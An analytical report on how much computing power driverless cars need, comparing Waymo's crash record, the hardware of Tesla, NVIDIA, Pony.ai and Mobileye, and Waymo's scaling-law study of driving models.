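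Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the company's estimate for human drivers. It also includes the IIHS result for crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, from a study covering about 50 million miles up to 2024.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference, by Waymo's count | Difference in reportable crashes, by IIHS's count |
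|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% (few crashes) |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, so most of the variation in its percentages comes from the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts that benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this increase, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's adjusted figure.

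*Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The first figure is better evidence of how well the computer sees and reacts in time, since a car has limited control over the driver behind it.

There is less evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes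 that involved a Waymo, and reports that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

A raw count of crashes can give the opposite impression. The same article reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. Of the 186 reported by October 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

### What the driverless cars carry

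This record is hard to match to a particular computer. Waymo published a rating of over 1,000 trillion operations per second in 2026, but it covers only the company's own chips for the early stages of sensor processing. Waymo has also used more than one generation of vehicle, so the rating may not apply to the computers that drove most of the 271 million miles.

Companies that buy their chips are more open about the ratings. In 2025 Pony.ai announced a robotaxi with four of NVIDIA's Orin-X chips, rated at 254 TOPS each, or 1,016 in total. That rating is for sparse networks, and the dense rate is about half that, or roughly 5e14 operations per second. WeRide announced a computer with two of NVIDIA's newer Thor chips, rated at 2,000 TOPS in total. Both companies run cars without drivers, but neither publishes the figures needed to calculate a crash rate like Waymo's.

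At 20–40% utilisation, Pony.ai's computer would perform 1e14 to 2e14 operations a second. The estimate for running SSD-Large on twelve cameras, 1.9e14, falls within that range. This supports the estimate only weakly, because nobody outside Pony.ai knows the utilisation, and its engineers may have chosen the chips using much the same calculation.

### Tesla's successive computers

Tesla has told customers since October 2016 that their cars need only new software to drive themselves. It has since decided that three versions of the cars' computer are inadequate for this.

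| Computer | Introduced | What Tesla first said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW2 and HW2.5 | 2016 and 2017 | Enough for full self-driving | Tesla replaced them with HW3 |
| HW3 | 2019 | Enough for full self-driving | In April 2026 Tesla said it wasn't enough |
| HW4, also called AI4 | 2023 | Enough for driving without supervision | Tesla still says so, but plans a version with twice the memory |

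In April 2026 Elon Musk said that HW3 lacks the memory bandwidth for unsupervised driving and that HW4 has eight times as much. About 4 million cars, half of Tesla's fleet, had HW3 and would need new cameras as well as new computers. Tesla planned special workshops to do the upgrades. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company passed over a question about the HW3 cars and promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year.

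Musk gave a more specific explanation at the shareholder meeting reported in December, blaming a fault in HW3's memory controller (Schock, 2026, *Tesla HW3*). Without the fault, HW3 would have had a third of HW4's effective bandwidth instead of an eighth. The upgrade is effectively cancelled, and owners will get a reduced version of the latest software, which they must supervise. Schilling (2026), in *Chipfehler*, calls the fault only the "supposed" reason for the limit.

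Tesla's latest account of HW3 is weak evidence of how many operations driving requires. If memory bandwidth is the problem, a chip with the same arithmetic rate and faster memory might have been enough. Tesla's networks have also grown since 2019, when it called HW3 sufficient, and a company that had to fit everything into HW3 might have designed them differently.

HW4 hasn't passed the test either, at least at the scale of Waymo's service. In April, etn.se reported that 13 of Tesla's 45 robotaxis in Austin had made trips with only remote monitoring, while the others had a supervisor on board. The cars hesitated at railway crossings, blocked intersections and dropped passengers off in the wrong place. By 22 September Tesla had registered 476 robotaxis in Texas, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of the company's self-driving programme. In October the Austin service still closed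 at 11 p.m. Musk said the company was "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles Times.

A pet on the road late at night is difficult for the camera to pick up, as well as for the computer to recognize. If the camera barely registers a grey kitten, a faster chip won't help much. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo, WeRide and Pony.ai also use LiDAR and radar.

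### Working out HW4's rating

Tesla's chips do most of their arithmetic in grids of 96 × 96 MAC units, or 9,216 in each grid. HW3's chip has two grids running at 2.0 billion cycles a second, and HW4's has three running at 2.2 billion. The formula for TOPS gives:

- HW3: 9,216 × 2 × 2 grids × 2.0 billion ≈ 74 TOPS per chip
- HW4: 9,216 × 2 × 3 grids × 2.2 billion ≈ 122 TOPS per chip

Each car has two chips, so the totals are about 147 and 243 TOPS. Tesla rounded HW3's down to 144.

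Published figures for HW4 differ partly because some sources count one chip and others count both. Overlooking the faster clock gives 111 TOPS per chip instead of 122. Higher figures can come from multiplying HW3's rating by a promised improvement. When Tesla presented HW3 in 2019, Musk expected the next chip to be about three times as good, which would turn HW3's 144 TOPS into 432. Calculated from the MAC units, the gain was only 1.65-fold.

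NVIDIA's headline figure for Thor is about 2,000, which makes it look more than eight times as powerful as HW4. But that rating is for 4-bit numbers in sparse networks, while HW4's is for 8-bit numbers in dense ones. The fairest comparison uses the Jetson T5000, the robot computer built on the same chip design:

| | Tesla HW3 | Tesla HW4 | NVIDIA Jetson T5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest advertised or calculated rating, TOPS | 147 | 243 | 2,070 |
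| Dense 8-bit rating, TOPS | 147 | 243 | 517 |
| Memory bandwidth, billion bytes per second | 48 | 384 | 273 |
| Operations per byte at full speed | 3,100 | 630 | 1,900 |

Measured the same way, Thor does about twice as many operations per second as HW4. The same difference in measurement explains why WeRide needs two Thor chips to reach the number that NVIDIA advertises for one.

Visconti's *The HW3 ghost* gives 384 for HW4's bandwidth and points out that this is higher than Orin's or Thor's. HW3's bandwidth, 48, is an eighth of HW4's. The last row assumes that 384 covers both chips. If it covers only one, the operations per byte are half as high for both Tesla computers, but HW3's figure is still almost five times HW4's.

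That difference matters more for a large network than the difference in TOPS. Suppose a network has to run 30 times a second, with its weights stored at one byte each and fetched from memory every time:

- HW3: 48 billion ÷ 30 = 1.6 billion weights at most
- HW4: 384 billion ÷ 30 = 12.8 billion weights at most
- Jetson T5000: 273 billion ÷ 30 = 9.1 billion weights at most

HW4 could therefore run a larger network of this kind than the Jetson, despite having half the arithmetic rate. Real limits are lower because the chip also has to move images and intermediate results. Memory capacity can also be a problem. HW4 has 32 billion bytes of memory, and Visconti reports that the planned version, AI4 Plus, would double that while adding only about 10% to processing power and bandwidth.

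### The cases for large and small computers

NVIDIA, which makes its money selling chips, argues for large computers because it expects cars to run models that can reason about new situations. One such model, the 10-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, is too slow even on Thor. That is a reason to buy faster chips only if a smaller model can't drive as well.

Chinese carmakers have gone furthest in this direction. In 2025 XPeng announced a car with three of its own Turing chips, rated at 2,250 TOPS combined. The driving model that Ye and colleagues built with XPeng needs about 2.5e14 FLOP/s, including attention, or 11% of that rating. The rest could cover low utilisation, tasks other than driving, and larger models later. Carmakers in XPeng's market also advertise TOPS to buyers, so the extra capacity has some marketing value even if the software never uses it.

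Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, argues the opposite. Its EyeQ6 High chip is rated at 34 TOPS, and its design for driverless vehicles uses four, for a total of 136. It says TOPS are a poor measure of how useful a chip is, because its own chips have several kinds of processor, each suited to a different part of the work. Mobileye sells the chips with its own software, so it can design the two to fit each other and profits from keeping the chip small.

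Comma.ai uses even less computation. It sells a device that steers, accelerates and brakes many ordinary cars, and the device runs its driving network on a phone chip from 2018. The chip's graphics processor peaks at about 1.5e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, less than a hundredth of HW4's rating. The device does more of the driving than Navlab 5 did, since it also controls the speed, but the human driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over when it misses something.

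The small systems don't yet have a driverless safety record to compare with Waymo's. If a four-chip Mobileye car eventually matched Waymo's crash rate on similar roads, the amount of computation known to be sufficient would fall to about 136 TOPS. Comma.ai's device can't lower that figure while a human supervises it.

### How driving models improve with size

Waymo has published the most detailed evidence on how more computation affects driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 transformers, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history and learned to jointly predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Its input was a list of objects, roads and traffic lights, so the study doesn't cover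 the computation needed to find them in camera images.

The team divided the models among seven training budgets, which spanned just over a factor of 100, and looked for the best model size at each budget. The best sizes followed these relations:

- number of parameters ∝ training computation^0.63
- number of training examples ∝ training computation^0.44

With ten times the training computation, the best model is therefore 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. The larger model takes roughly 4.3 times as much computation to run. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does.

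Prediction error fell roughly as a power law, but more slowly than that at the largest amounts of computation. The formula fitted much better when it included a minimum error. This minimum might come from the unpredictability of road users, which no amount of computation can remove. It might also come from the limited data or the simplified list of objects, in which case better input would lower it.

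A low prediction error doesn't guarantee good driving, because a small mistake can take the car into situations that the human drivers never entered. The team therefore adapted the models to plan for one car and let them drive in 30-second simulations. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed less often, and the trend again followed a curve with a floor.

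We can't use that curve to estimate how much computation it takes to match the human crash rate. Driving too slowly counts as a failure, as does a collision, and the simulated car never had to detect a pedestrian in the dark. Baniodeh and colleagues also say that the range of computation they tested is too narrow to establish that the driving results follow a power law.

The study does provide enough detail to estimate the computation for this kind of planner. Take a model with 25 encoder layers, 25 decoder layers and a width of 400, which has 112 million parameters, close to the largest they trained. The encoder reads the scene as 673 tokens. The decoder then writes a possible path for the car as 22 tokens, and in the simulations it wrote 128 paths for every decision. By the study's own formula:

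- reading the scene: about 9.3e10 FLOPs
- writing 128 paths: 128 × 3.1e9 ≈ 3.9e11 FLOPs

At ten decisions a second, that comes to about 4.9e12 FLOP/s. This is at least 40 times the earlier estimate for a conventional planner and a small prediction network, but less than half the computation for a small detector on twelve cameras and under 3% of that for SSD-Large. A model trained with ten times the computation would need about 2e13 FLOP/s to run the same way.

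Changing the number of paths also trades computation for accuracy. When the team varied the number from 8 to 1,024, a small model generating many paths could match a larger model generating few, but beyond a certain point the larger model was the better use of computation. In the worked example, generating 16 paths instead of 128 would cut total computation to less than a third. A car could generate more paths at a busy junction and fewer on an empty road.

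Scale also helped in other studies, though they measured different things. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a model that generates driving video, and it used models with 650,000 to 650 million parameters to predict the final performance of a much larger one. Performance there meant how well the model predicts video, not how well it drives. Baniodeh and colleagues also cite work at the self-driving company Nuro in which the largest models began to overfit, meaning they learned details of their training data that didn't carry over to new situations. The Nuro team, which had a much smaller training budget, warned against scaling beyond a certain point.

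### Backup chips, spare capacity and outside help

The rating of a driverless car's computer can be higher than driving requires, partly because it includes backup chips. If each of HW4's two chips could run the whole program alone, 122 TOPS would be enough for driving and the other chip would be a backup. If Tesla splits the program between them, driving needs all 243 TOPS. A car without a driver would still need the backup, so it counts toward the computing power to install but not toward the amount driving requires.

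Spare capacity for later software is harder to subtract, because companies don't publish how much of their chips' capacity they use. A robotaxi may stay in service for years while its networks grow. Tesla's experience with HW3 shows why a carmaker would install more computing capacity than its current software uses, since replacing 4 million computers costs far more than fitting larger ones at the factory.

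Human help also makes the car's computer look more capable than it is. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff when the software can't interpret a scene, such as a road partly closed by an accident. A human brain then does part of the computation. This help comes too slowly to prevent most collisions, so it does little to explain Waymo's low crash rate. It matters more for whether the car can finish its trip. Without it, the computer might need a larger model to handle confusing scenes, even if it didn't need to react faster.

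Detailed maps also reduce the computation driving requires. A car that has the position of every lane, kerb and traffic light in memory doesn't have to work them all out from its cameras, though it still has to locate itself on the map and notice changes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record therefore shows that the computer is enough for those roads with a map, whereas a person can drive in an unfamiliar town without one.

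A company could test whether less computation would be enough by running the same software on a more powerful and a less powerful computer in identical cars and comparing the crashes. Tesla has unintentionally come closest to this test. Its HW3 and HW4 cars have the same driver-assistance functions, and etn.se reports that the HW3 cars perform worse. But the two versions differ in their cameras as well as in memory bandwidth and arithmetic rate, and human drivers in both prevent many of the crashes that would reveal the difference.
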